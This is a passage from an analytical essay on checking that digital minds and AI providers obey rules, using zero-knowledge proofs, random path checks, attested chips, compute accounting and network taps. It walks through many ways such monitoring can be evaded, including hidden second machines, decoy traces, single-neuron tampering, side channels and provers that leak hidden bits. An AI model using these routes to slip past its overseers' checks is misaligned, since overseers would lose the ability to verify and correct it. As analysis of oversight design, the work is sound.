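The protocol assumes trace separation, which means that if two models give sufficiently different outputs, their internal states also differ in enough places for a random path to reveal it. Experiments support this for the models tested. Anchuri and colleagues compared a language model with a version of it trained for conversation and found measurable differences in every layer they examined. They also tried to forge traces by adjusting the internal values to fit a chosen output. None of the forgeries came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks.

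But the assumption only covers someone who runs a different model. If a cheat instead alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating by language models as an open problem.

This test could provide good evidence that a digital person had run their own mind and not substituted another, but it would provide no evidence about what that mind had thought. If the person designed a weapon, the trace would still be genuine, and every neuron on every path would pass. To detect the violation, the overseer would have to add the rule's predicate to the check, and a brief violation would again be hard to find.

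In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) have the user mix a few test tokens with known results into an encrypted prompt, so the provider can't tell which tokens the user will check. This catches a provider that uses a different model. However, with three test tokens and a 100-token prompt, a provider that leaves out one token at random still passes 97% of the time.

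### Can penalties make up for missed violations?

Even a small chance of detection can deter people if the penalty is large enough. Let g be what someone gains from a violation, a the chance of an audit, p the chance that the audit finds the violation, and F the penalty. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will obey if

a × p × F > g.

Lim and Yong apply this to their 70-billion-parameter test, where p is 3/161. The penalty must be more than 53.7 times the gain if the overseer audits every case, and more than 537 times if it audits one in ten.

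Random checks could work well against repeated violations with a modest gain. Someone who secretly exceeds the resource limit every day faces a new random sample each time. If each audit has a 3/161 chance of catching them, they have a 50% chance of being caught within 37 audits and a 95% chance within 160. The samples have to be independent, though. Lim and Yong can combine twelve requests into one proof, which takes 182 seconds instead of an estimated 1,188, but the twelve then share one sample and count as one audit.

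Deterrence works much less well against someone designing a weapon that could kill thousands. They may need to succeed only once, and may not care what happens to them afterwards. No fine or prison sentence can be a thousand times worse than thousands of deaths, and punishment doesn't reverse them. An overseer that can't tolerate even one violation needs a high chance of detecting it, preferably before anyone acts on the design.

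Large penalties also make mistakes more harmful. If the overseer checks only one episode in a thousand and raises the penalty a thousandfold to compensate, the classifier will wrongly flag fewer innocent people, but each of them will face the larger penalty.

### Disputes between two provers

A referee can easily find a single bad step if two parties run the same computation and at least one is honest. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol for this, based on an earlier method called refereed delegation. Both parties commit to their traces, which are step-by-step records of the computation, and the referee narrows down where the traces first differ.

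Suppose the traces have eight steps, and the parties agree on the starting point but not on step 8. The referee asks both for step 4, and their entries match. Each entry includes a hash of everything before it, so all earlier steps match too. Their entries for step 6 differ, but those for step 5 match, so the dispute is about step 6. The referee recalculates only that step to see who is right. A trace of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

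Running a mind twice and having a referee resolve any disagreement would take far less computation than a full proof. The second run about doubles the computation, and the referee adds almost none. Some blockchain systems already accept computations by default and use a similar process when someone objects.

A second party to rerun the computation would be hard to find. It would need the person's complete starting state and every input, which would expose the whole mind to a stranger. The two runs would have to match exactly, so ordinary floating-point differences could cause disputes between honest parties. If the second party were a copy of the person, it might well have the same reasons to lie as the original.

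### Opening a block or proving it

Opening blocks takes much less computation than proving them, but it shows the overseer whatever they contain. At 299 blocks a day, an overseer would see about 109,000 pieces of a person's mental life each year. The overseer might also be tempted to pick specific blocks instead of random ones, such as those from the hour the person spent with a political group. The person could prevent this by insisting that the block numbers come from a public source of randomness that neither side controls.

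If the person proves the chosen blocks in zero knowledge instead, the overseer learns only that they passed. Neither Lim and Yong's system nor the lightweight protocol does this. However, Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof for just the sampled path, which they expect to be faster than proving the whole network. FlashProve-Next is designed to hide both the contents and the positions of its samples, since even a position could reveal something about a secret model.

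Repeated openings are especially risky when the committed data is encoded. Song points out that if a prover keeps revealing values from the same encoded list, an observer will eventually have enough to reconstruct the data. In the example above, any three of the ten encoded numbers determine the polynomial and therefore the entire trace. A digital person who committed to their long-term memories once in this form and opened a few values every day would eventually reveal all of those memories. To prevent this, FlashProve-Next checks such values inside the zero-knowledge proof and never publishes them.

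## How can a proof cover everything the mind computes?

Suppose a digital person owns two machines. On the first, they read, answer letters and prove every step. On the second, they run a copy of themselves, saved that morning, which designs a weapon. The proofs the overseer receives are all valid, but they cover only the first machine.

Coverage is the share of a mind's total computation that has been proved to follow the rules. Suppose a person runs a mind on two machines and submits proofs only for the first. If the machines do equal amounts of computation, coverage is 50%, but a verifier can't calculate that figure from the proofs. Incrementally verifiable computation (IVC) links each state to the next, so the person can't leave an hour out of the first machine's history. It doesn't expose the second machine, whose history is a separate branch that the person never submits.

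The submitted trace might also be a decoy. The person could run a copy of themselves on made-up sights and sounds, record the copy's harmless day, and prove that this trace followed the program and obeyed the rule. The compliance claim doesn't require the trace to record the day the person actually spent.

### Why mathematics alone can't close the gap

A procedure that checks only the commitments and proofs a person's machine sends to the overseer can't detect a second machine that sends nothing. The first machine can send exactly the same messages whether or not the second exists, so a procedure that accepts an honest person with one machine must also accept a person who is hiding another. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because this argument doesn't depend on how the proofs work.

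The overseer could try to demand enough proving work to use up all the person's computing power. But it would first have to know how much hardware the person had, which is a fact about the physical world.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split a similar problem into four checks. They were writing about states that want to verify each other's large AI projects, but the same checks apply to a mind:

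- The declared computation happened as declared.
- It obeyed the rules.
- The known machines did nothing else.
- There are no unknown machines.

A zero-knowledge proof can settle the second check and help with the first, but the other two need evidence about hardware. Someone trying to hide a violation will choose whichever check is easiest to get around, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check. Small violations that get past different checks can also add up to a large one.

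### Tying proofs to machines

Each source of physical or institutional evidence requires the overseer to trust someone, and each leaves something out.

| Source of evidence | What the overseer must trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attested chips | The manufacturer, and the secrecy of the chips' keys | Machines without the feature |
| Register of chips | Factories, inspectors and cameras | Smuggled, older or exempt chips |
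| Power and memory accounting | The sensors, and estimates of the chips' efficiency | Computation smaller than the measurement error |
| Network taps | The taps and whoever holds their keys | Computation inside one machine |
| Informants | People who know about a violation and will report it | A person acting alone |
| Signed outside actions | Everyone who carries out the mind's requests | Harm within private thought, and help from accomplices |

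An attested chip holds a secret key that its owner can't read, and uses it to sign statements about the program it is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors, attached to AI chips, that would issue verifiable "receipts" of what data a chip processed and how. A receipt that included the commitment to a digital person's trace would show that the trace came from a real chip. Ruling out other uses of that chip would require receipts for everything it ran, numbered so that the person couldn't discard one unnoticed.

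Such hardware has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such security technologies from Intel and AMD. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could use it to sign false receipts. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the chip itself once the chip has left the factory, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

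A more drastic version would also cover hidden machines by making chips slow down or stop unless they regularly received permission to continue. If a chip is running a person, whoever grants permission can stop that person from thinking. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also describe a milder design in which the chip owner grants the permissions and the overseer only monitors them.

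*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas data centres can be hard to find, and many small ones can work together as one. A register would track chips from the factory to their destruction, and inspectors would check random samples. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stayed in place. Alternatively, servers around the world could verify a chip's rough location by timing its replies.

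Those plans are for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A mind might need only three H100s to run at human speed, and a single one could run it at a third of that speed. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so the overseer would be looking for a few chips among millions. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a register could exempt people with only a few chips, but that exemption would cover most places where someone could hide a mind.

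### Accounting for every hour of computation

The overseer has to rule out undeclared work even on registered chips. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the owner shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to carry out a violation.

Suppose ten chips run for 24 hours, which is 240 chip-hours, and each can do at most 100 units of work an hour. The person proves 9,600 units of work. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum, that work took

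9,600 / (100 × 0.4) = 240 chip-hours,

and the whole day is accounted for. If they could have run at 50%, the work took only 192 chip-hours. The remaining 48 would be enough to run two chips all day on something else.

A chip can run at below 1% to about 90% of its maximum, depending on the task. Power meters narrow the range, but the power each operation needs varies with temperature, cooling, wear and the type of calculation. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

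That error matters more for a mind because proofs take so much computation that unproved thinking is easy to hide among them. A person who needs 270 H100s for proofs and three for thinking could run a second mind, without proofs, on three more, or about 1.1% of the total. An error of 5% could hide four such minds.

The person could also declare a long calculation whose answer they already knew, skip it, and spend the time on something else. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicated work and unused calculations, and requiring intermediate results as well as final answers. A full proof already commits to the intermediate results, but the person could still reuse ones saved from an earlier run.

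Another check is to compare a chip's memory with its declared task. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory for this purpose. For a digital person, a complete snapshot would be a copy of their mind. The processor could instead hash the memory and delete the snapshot, and the person could prove that the hash matched their committed state. They would still have to trust the processor to delete the snapshot.

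Informants could report violations that the sensors miss, but a digital person with three hidden chips may need no colleagues who could report a violation. By contrast, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, any of whom might have reported one.

### Commitments and taps during AI training

The most detailed proposal for combining zero-knowledge proofs with physical evidence concerns the training of large AI models. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, described how a company could prove that it trained a model by a declared procedure and stayed within a limit on computation. It works in four stages:

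1. Before training, the company commits to the procedure, the data and the model's starting weights.
2. At every training step, it hashes six sets of intermediate values in each layer of the model and publishes the hashes in a chain.
3. Devices called network taps independently hash the data that passes between machines.
4. After the auditor has signed the end of the chain, it reveals which steps it wants to check. The company reruns them and proves that the results match both its own hashes and those from the taps.

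Without the taps, all the evidence would come from the company, which could publish a consistent set of hashes for "phantom computations" that never took place. The hashes must match the traffic that the taps record on the cables. The taps also count the exchanges between machines, so the totals would differ if the company ran more training steps than it declared.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% overhead to training a model with 405 billion parameters. They contrast that with an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues of an overhead of about 500,000 times. Nobody has built the designs behind either estimate. Of the new overhead, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured only the part that comes from making the computation exactly repeatable, which was 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s.

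Much of the saving comes from proving only a small part of the computation. Within each checked step, the auditor samples individual results, which cuts the proving work by a factor of about 82,000. Even so, a proof of one full step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours. The plan therefore includes only ten of these proofs in a run of 100,000 steps, along with many smaller checks, and a single bad step would usually go undetected. A digital person who had to prove every moment of their computation could not expect an overhead as low as 2% to 10%.

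The taps also miss data that passes between chips inside one machine. This leaves a gap even in AI training, where thousands of machines constantly exchange data. The gap could be much larger for a digital person, because machines of the kind used in the tests hold eight H100s. A mind that needs three could run entirely inside one machine, and its thoughts would never cross a tapped cable.

The design also doesn't protect against someone who tampers with a tap or colludes with whoever runs it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen unsolved problems and estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months. The riskiest problem is proving that a model's training calculations were done correctly in the arithmetic GPUs use. Nobody has done this for a full language model.

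Hardware errors are another difficulty. Large computing companies have reported roughly one silent error, in which a chip returns a wrong result without warning, for every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A mind running on three GPUs would have one every five months to four years. Its real trace would then contain a step that didn't follow its program. An honest person would have to admit the error or prove a corrected trace that differed from what they had lived through, and a dishonest person could pass off a deliberate change as an error.

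### Copies and replays

Digital people have their own reasons to prevent secret copies. Someone who obtained a person's code could run thousands of copies in terrible conditions. They could also keep resetting the person to the same moment and trying different words until the person agreed to something.

One design for protecting people from this encrypts a person's mind so that outsiders can run it but can't read or alter it. A small tamper-resistant device holds a secret key and a counter. Before the mind receives each input, the device signs the input together with the counter's value and adds one to the counter. The mind does not continue without the right signature.

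Suppose the device's counter stands at 8. The device signs the message "hello" with that number, and the counter moves to 9. If an attacker resets the mind to step 8 and tries "goodbye", the mind won't run, because the device can no longer sign anything new with the number 8. The attacker can replay "hello", but that only produces the same experience again. A person who wanted to make a copy could name a second device, and the copy would continue under that device's counter.

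A trusted party that signs every input could replace the device, but the mind would have to wait for a reply each time. Without trusted hardware or a trusted party, an ordinary computer can always run the same saved state on several different inputs. Protocols based on quantum computers might remove the need for trust, but nobody has worked out the details. The encryption is also far too slow today. Its strongest form would slow a mind by a factor of around ten billion, though combinations that need less computation may be possible.

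An overseer could use the same counter to confirm that a protected mind had only one history. But the design assumes that the person wants to destroy every unprotected copy of themselves, and someone who planned to break the rules would want to keep one. The overseer would therefore have to supervise the person when they first entered the protected form, and would still need the register of chips in case an older copy was running elsewhere.

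### Making outside actions depend on a proof

If the overseer can't find the second machine, it could try to make that machine's thoughts useless by having laboratories, banks and employers accept a digital person's requests only if the process that made the compliance proofs had signed them. The copy on the second machine could still design a weapon, but laboratories would refuse its orders.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a small system built on this principle. In its main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a limit without revealing the amount. The receiving service first issues a single-use number, and the proof covers that number, the order and the identities of both agents. In tests, the service rejected an order with no proof, one with an altered proof, and one with a valid proof made for a different order.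 Making a proof took 6.2 milliseconds, since it only had to show that one amount was below a limit.

The rule works only if every route to the action requires a proof, because, as Gopalakrishna writes, "no proof system constrains an endpoint that remains reachable without one". A biological accomplice could place the laboratory order without a proof, since biological people have none to attach. The copy could also send its finished order to the first machine, which would sign it as if it were an ordinary errand. To stop this, the predicate would have to detect that the order is dangerous, which raises all the difficulties of the content rule.

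Proofs about a whole mind would also take much longer. A wait of several minutes, as with FlashProve, might be acceptable for a laboratory order but would make conversation impossible. The overseer would have to decide which actions were dangerous enough to justify the wait. Like a rule about outputs, a rule that required proofs only for those actions would not cover mind crime.

### Valid proofs about false data

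Even a proof from the right machine can be based on false information. Suppose the trading limit is $10 million and an agent's real order is for $12.5 million. If the agent commits to $7.35 million instead, it can still make a valid proof that the committed number is below the limit. Gopalakrishna calls this a gap in source integrity, because the proof is about the committed value, which may differ from the value in the official record.

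The resource rule has the same weakness when a person trains another mind on a rented computer. If the computer used 17 units and the person records 9, the proof will show that 9 is within the limit of 15. The rental company could sign the true figure, as the sender would sign a consent letter, but this helps only if the overseer trusts the company and knows about the rental.

Gopalakrishna's solution uses an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that signs a statement about the program inside it. The enclave reads the official record and makes the commitment. Its signed statement includes a hash of the commitment, the rule and the one-time number, and the proof includes a hash of the signed statement, so neither the statement nor the proof can be paired with a substitute for the other. The tests so far have used a mock signing authority whose secret key anyone can work out. They show that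 the parts work together but provide no evidence that real hardware would be secure.

The signed statement identifies the program that read the data, but the computer around the enclave could still give that program false data. Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection that runs directly from the official record into the enclave. This can work for a bank balance, but most of what a mind sees and hears, such as the view from a window, has no official record that anyone could sign. Someone could also deceive an honest person, for example by supplying false laboratory results that made a poison look like a medicine. The deceived person's trace would be genuine, and it would show them trying to cure a disease.

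### How much hardware would the overseer have to watch?

Complete coverage requires knowing what machines exist, whether or not zero-knowledge proofs keep the thoughts on them private. An overseer that read every thought on one machine would still miss the computation on a second, and so would Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector. If the thoughts are to stay private, the monitoring devices must also not leak them. Baker and colleagues suggest simple devices with published designs that both sides could inspect. These devices would be physically able to send out only a small amount of agreed information.

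How much surveillance is needed depends heavily on the rule. Training a large new mind would probably take many chips for a long time, so a register that left out small owners could still help enforce the resource rule. Scher and Thiergart also suggest connecting groups of, say, 128 chips to the outside world through links fast enough for text but too slow for the groups to train a mind together. Inspectors could check those links without learning anything about the thoughts on the chips.

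The content rule would require far more monitoring. If three chips are enough to run a mind that can design a weapon, the monitoring threshold would have to be roughly a thousand times lower than for the AI projects Baker and colleagues consider. Inspectors would need access to small offices, university laboratories and some private homes. Most of the people they visited would be biological and would never have run a digital mind.

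## What does a zero-knowledge proof still reveal?

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true, along with any information made public with it. Information that an overseer can work out from the statement does not count as a leak. For a compliance proof, the statement includes the commitments, the predicate, the length of the trace and the fact that the predicate returned yes.

A working service also reveals information outside the statement being proved, such as when each proof arrives. Song's FlashProve-Next therefore lists everything the simulator may be given, including the customer's request, the visible reply, the number of hidden reasoning tokens, the published rules for refusing requests and a public log of outages. Anything else an observer sees must not depend on secrets. That includes a proof's size, its arrival time and whether the provider produces one at all.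 A digital person and an overseer would need a similar list, and the overseer could learn something about the person from each item on it.

### Searching a mind with yes-or-no questions

Each demand for a proof asks a yes-or-no question, and an overseer that can choose its questions freely can use them to search a mind. Suppose a city has 1,048,576 residents, numbered from 0, and one of them told a digital person about a corrupt official. The overseer writes a predicate that finds the message in the trace and tests whether the sender's number is below 524,288. If the person can prove it, the overseer splits the lower half next, and if they can't, it splits the upper half. After 20 demands one resident is left, because 2^20 = 1,048,576. With eight residents, three demands are enough:

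```
The informant is resident 5.

demand             proof?    still possible
number below 4     no        4 5 6 7
number below 6     yes       4 5
number below 5     no        5
```

Each of these proofs can be perfectly zero-knowledge. The overseer could also combine the question with a real rule, such as "designed no weapon, and the informant's number is below 524,288", so that anyone who refused to prove it would look like a weapon designer.

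Genuine rules reveal much less per answer than a question that splits the possibilities in half, which yields one bit of information. If innocent people pass a rule 99.9% of the time, each answer yields about 0.011 bits on average, so roughly 1,750 answers would be needed to match the 20 bits above. Most of that information would come from the rare failures.

A cap on the number of questions therefore helps most when the questions are intrusive. On average, five answers can narrow a million residents to no fewer than about 33,000. If the overseer had to fix its predicates in advance and apply the same ones to everyone, it couldn't tailor a question to someone's last answer. It could still find the informant, though, by asking about all 20 binary digits of the informant's number at once.

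In *The limits of cryptographic privacy*, Narula (2025) expects demands for proofs to grow and worries about a world in which "constant proving replaces constant disclosure". Once proofs are automatic, services may ask for them simply because they can, and people may comply without thinking because no specific data leaks.

### Auditing the questions

Database researchers have studied a similar problem with statistics about confidential records. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* describes an auditor that keeps earlier questions and answers and checks whether combining them with a new answer would reveal something confidential. If an overseer knows that a person spent 12 units on training other minds in a week, and then asks for the total from Monday to Saturday, an answer of 3 reveals that the person spent 9 on Sunday, so the auditor should refuse the second question.

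But refusals also reveal information, as *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* points out. Suppose the overseer learns that the most the person spent on any of three days was 9 units, and then asks for the maximum over the first two. If that is also 9, the auditor can answer, because the overseer still won't know on which day the person spent 9. If it is lower, an answer would reveal that the person spent 9 on the third day, so the auditor refuses. But the overseer knows how the auditor decides, and so learns the same fact from the refusal.

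The auditor can avoid this by deciding from the questions and past answers alone, without access to the mind, and refusing whenever any possible answer would reveal too much. The overseer learns nothing from a refusal because it could have predicted it. However, the auditor will refuse many questions whose true answers would have been harmless. Researchers have developed methods for sums, maximums and similar statistics. But a predicate can be any program, and there is no practical way to determine what an arbitrary set of programs would jointly reveal.

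### What differential privacy can add

Differential privacy limits what answers reveal by making them partly random. A method of answering is ε-differentially private if changing one record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise. The factor is then 3, so one answer leaves real doubt about the truth. The factors multiply over independent answers, so after 20 answers the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3^20, about 3.5 billion.

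For a digital person, a record might be one episode of thought. The content rule has to detect a single forbidden episode, but differential privacy is designed to hide the effect of any single episode. Suppose ε = 1 and the method wrongly reports a breach for 1% of innocent traces. If we replace one episode in an innocent trace with a forbidden one, such as designing a weapon, the chance of a report can rise to at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%, which is too low for the rule to be of much use.

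The method works much better for statistics about a population, such as how many of a million digital people used more than half their training allowance. Adding a small random number to the total would hide any one person's contribution and barely change the result. Each person could prove that their contribution was correct, and whoever added the random number could prove that they drew it fairly.

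### When no proof arrives

A missing proof can reveal a secret even if every completed proof is perfectly private. Song considers an AI provider whose honest computation sometimes falls outside the permitted rounding error, so that it can't make a valid proof. Whether this happens depends on hidden numbers inside the model. Suppose one set of hidden instructions never causes a failure, while another causes one in every 2^20 responses, or about one in a million. After 2^20 requests, an observer will have seen at least one failure with probability

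1 − (1 − 2^−20)^(2^20) ≈ 63%

under the second set of instructions, and none under the first. A lower failure rate only means that the observer needs more requests. Strict zero knowledge therefore requires that no failure depend on secrets at all. Announcing the failures as outages wouldn't help, because an outage triggered by a failed proof still depends on the hidden computation.

Song addresses this by setting the tolerance so that an honest run always passes, provided that the hardware and software stay within stated error limits. They can exceed those limits without anyone noticing. With a default setting in PyTorch, a popular library for running AI models, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of calculation in a small model exceeded the limits, some by a factor of about 30.

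A classifier's false alarm has the same effect on an innocent mind. The person can't prove that the episode passed, and the overseer learns that something in it resembled weapon design. Suppose, as before, that 1% of people work or think close to weapons and trigger a false alarm in one episode out of 10, while everyone else does so in one out of 100,000. If a randomly chosen innocent person can't prove one particular episode, the probability that they belong to the 1% rises to

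(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 99%.

The overseer has found someone who often thinks about such subjects, perhaps because they write thrillers.

Allowing a limited number of flags would hide this, since anyone within the limit could complete the proof whether or not the classifier had flagged a particular episode. The proof would fail only for someone who exceeded the limit. Alternatively, the person could encrypt the classifier's verdict so that only a court could read it, and prove that the encrypted verdict was genuine. This proof would succeed for both guilty and innocent people, but everyone would have to trust the court to decrypt verdicts only when the law allowed.

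An overseer can't ignore missing proofs, because a dishonest prover can also exploit refusals. Solberg describes a server that keeps refusing requests until the client's random number gives a favorable result, and suggests that clients count refusals. Solberg's system, Sable, can also fail when the server is honest, because its whole-number model is undefined when an intermediate value grows too large. If the model is public, a client can rerun the input to confirm that the failure was real, but an overseer can't do this with a private mind.

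### Size, timing and activity

An observer can learn something from how long each proof takes and how large it is, even when every proof succeeds. Tramer, Boneh and Paterson showed in *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* that a remote attacker could use timing and network traffic to identify the secret payee of any transaction in the private digital currencies Zcash and Monero, without breaking the cryptography. They also found that the time Zcash's software took to make a proof depended on the amount of money sent.

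A digital person's proofs could leak information in similar ways. Folding schemes such as SuperNova save work by proving only the type of step that the mind has just run, so someone who could time the steps might be able to tell whether the mind was forming a memory or running a chemistry simulator. If the person made proofs only while awake, the overseer would learn when they slept. Even numbering the proofs in order would reveal how many the person had made since the last one the overseer saw. FlashProve-Next uses random identifiers partly because a counter would show each customer how busy the others were.

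The usual defence is to pad different computations with dummy work until they look the same from outside. FlashProve-Next makes the same number of checks for every response, even when the random choice selects the same item twice, and releases proofs at fixed deadlines even if they are ready early. It also rounds lengths up to a power of two, though an observer still learns the rounded length. One test with 152 tokens used a length of 256. This rounding less than doubles any length, and it adds about a third overall if lengths are spread evenly between one power of two and the next.

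Padding everything to one length would hide that too, but the extra computation depends heavily on the proof system. For an early design, Song estimated that a single proof would commit to about 0.12 trillion values at a padded length of 1,024 tokens and about 4 trillion at 32,768. After a redesign, the estimate is 3.3 to 3.5 billion at 4,096 tokens and 5.2 to 6.6 billion at 32,768, so an eightfold increase in length requires only about 1.5 to 2 times as many committed values. Unlike these sampled proofs, a full proof would have to cover every dummy step.

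A person who slept eight hours a day would have to prove eight hours of dummy steps to hide their sleep, which would increase the computation needed for their proofs by 50%. Hiding bursts of hard thinking would take even more. Someone who usually thought at a tenth of their top speed would have to make proofs as if they always thought at top speed. If they needed 270 H100s for proofs at their usual speed, they would need 2,700 to hide the bursts.

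A prover that shares a processor with other programs can also leak information through the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Another program can sometimes work out what the prover is doing by timing its own use of the cache. *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (2025) found that some of the arithmetic libraries and hash functions in proof software are vulnerable to such attacks. Sharing a batch is worse in a system without zero knowledge. Anyone who checks a batched Sable proof needs every prompt in the batch and sees some internal values from each, so two digital people who combined their proofs to save money would expose their thoughts to each other's overseers.

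Whoever supplies the proof software could also design it to leak information. Biryukov, Feher and Vitto (2019) found that a maliciously modified prover could hide about 70 bits in a proof of the kind Zcash uses, and that the proof would look normal to honest users. At that rate, two proofs could carry a 128-bit encryption key. A digital person whose overseer supplied the software would have good reason to inspect it or write their own.

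### How many proofs are safe?

Repeated openings of the same encoded data eventually reveal all of it, and for Sable it is possible to calculate how soon. A column of 2^23 weights becomes 2^24 encoded numbers, and any half of these determine the whole column. Each proof opens 153 random groups of four. If the groups never repeated, about 13,700 proofs would expose the column. Because some do repeat, the expected share revealed after T proofs is

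1 − e^(−153T / 2^22),

which reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. This is why Solberg recommends the present system only for models whose weights are already public. A digital person who committed to their long-term memories this way and made one proof a minute would expose all of them in about 13 days.

A hiding commitment mixes random numbers into the data before encoding it. In the earlier example, any three encoded numbers revealed a three-number trace. If the person adds two random numbers to the trace, the first two openings reveal nothing, provided they avoid the trace's own positions. The third opening begins to leak information about the trace, and the fifth reveals all of it. Adding more random numbers allows more openings before anything leaks, but the number is still limited.

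FlashProve's limit of about 16 million requests per commitment is 688,127 batches, according to Solberg. At three minutes and 40 seconds per batch, one GPU would take almost five years to reach that limit, but 270 GPUs sharing a commitment would reach it in less than a week. The person would then need to make a new commitment.

FlashProve-Next never publishes the opened values, so it has no limit of this kind. Song calculates that the main statistical leak would give an observer an advantage of only about 2^−88 even after 2^48 proofs, assuming the underlying cryptography is secure and no proof fails for a secret reason. The newer, faster version doesn't yet have a complete argument for zero knowledge.

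Restoring a backup could undo this protection. Each proof hides secret values by adding fresh random numbers, called masks. Suppose a mask of 17 turns the secret value 40 into 57. If restoring a backup makes the machine draw the same mask again, a new secret value of 43 becomes 60. Anyone who sees both results can subtract them and learn that the secret rose by 3. Song therefore requires providers to erase masks after use and never restore them from a snapshot. Digital people might routinely restore backups and copy themselves, so their masks would have to come from a source outside the backup.

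### Combining proofs with outward behaviour

Even when a proof is zero-knowledge, an overseer can learn more by combining the proved statement with other facts. Suppose a person publishes a forecast that only program 3 or program 10 could have produced, and then proves that they never ran program 3. The overseer now knows that they ran program 10, although the proof itself doesn't reveal which programs they ran.

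Missing proofs are especially revealing when the overseer also knows what the person was doing. Suppose a friend visits someone one day in ten, and the person fails to produce 12 daily proofs in a year, all on days when the friend visited. If the failures were unrelated to the visits, the chance of this would be one in a trillion. The overseer could reasonably conclude that they talk about something the classifier mistakes for weapon design, and it might start investigating the friend as well.

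The hardware monitoring needed for coverage would reveal many more facts of this kind. Power meters could show when the person was thinking hardest, and network taps could show whom they were writing to at the time. Replacing daily proofs with monthly ones would hide the exact days of any failures, but the overseer might then learn of a real weapon design a month late.

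## Should the rules be public or secret?

If an overseer publishes its predicates, digital people can see exactly what they must avoid, but so can anyone looking for a gap. In the toy probe with weights of 3 and −2 and a limit of 10, the state (6, 2) scores 14 and fails. Someone who knows the weights can work out that raising the second number to 4 lowers the score to 10, which passes. A predicate for a weapons rule may even describe the weapon, because a test that recognises a working recipe for nerve gas has to contain enough of the recipe to tell it from one that fails.

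If the overseer keeps the predicate secret, nobody outside can tell whether it also tests for something else, such as criticism of the government.

Publishing hashes of forbidden files instead of the files themselves helps a little, but a designer could hash several candidate designs and learn which ones the overseer considers dangerous. Short entries are also easy to guess. A 20-letter DNA sequence has about a trillion possible values, and a single graphics processor can hash them all within minutes.

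### The case for secrecy

*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) is a draft standard for software agents that act on the Ethereum blockchain under rules they can't read. It compares this to a corporate expense card. The card network checks every purchase against fraud rules that it hides from the cardholder, because "a published fraud rule is a published evasion guide".

Under the proposal, an operator commits to its rules. When an agent requests a payment, the operator applies the rules to the request and proves in zero knowledge that the committed rules allow it. A program on the blockchain checks the proof before releasing the payment. The proof covers a general interpreter that reads the rules as data, so the operator can change its rules every week without replacing the proof-checking software. An overseer could update its predicates in the same way, although proving a general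 interpreter takes more computation than proving a single built-in rule.

Some public authorities have similar reasons for secrecy. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) accepts that the methods for choosing which tax returns to audit or which air passengers to search may have to stay partly hidden to keep tax cheats and terrorists from getting around them.

A secret rule doesn't stay secret if people can test it freely. An agent could find a hidden payment limit by submitting slightly different amounts and seeing which ones pass, using the same halving method that an overseer could use to search a mind. A digital person would have to be more careful, since each failed attempt might count as a breach.

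### The case against secrecy

Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a system of rules must meet several conditions to count as law. One is promulgation, or making the rules known to the people they bind. Fuller accepted that few citizens ever read the law, but he thought publication worthwhile even if only one in a hundred did, because others follow the example of those who know the rules. Publication also lets people criticise a bad law and notice when officials ignore it.

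A vaccine researcher who can't read a secret predicate doesn't know which methods to avoid, and may give up the whole subject to be safe. If the predicate flags most virologists, outside experts can't point that out. Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their design, where a rejected agent can't tell whether the operator correctly applied a harsh rule or misapplied a fair one.

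An overseer can also use a secret rule to find dissenters. Suppose a secret list of 1,000 forbidden files contains 999 weapon blueprints and one banned political pamphlet. Hardly anyone reads weapon blueprints, so nearly every mind that failed to provide a proof would have read the pamphlet. Everyone else would assume that the overseer had caught a weapon designer.

A partial answer is to publish the rule and keep only the detection method secret. Expense cardholders, for example, know that fraud is illegal but not how it is detected. An overseer could likewise publish the rule "never design a weapon able to kill thousands" and hide the classifier's weights. This is fair only if a flag leads to an investigation in which a reviewer applies the published rule. If the flag itself counts as the breach, the hidden weights determine what is forbidden, and nobody bound by the rule can read them.

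The resource rule needs no secrecy, since knowing that the limit is 15 units doesn't help anyone exceed it. The listed-program rule needs very little, because people have to recognise the forbidden programs to avoid them.

### What an overseer can prove about a hidden rule

Kroll and colleagues describe how an authority can keep a decision rule secret and still answer for it. Applied to compliance proofs, their method has five steps:

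1. The overseer publishes a dated commitment to the predicate before it demands any proofs. It then can't swap a biased rule for a neutral one before a court sees it.
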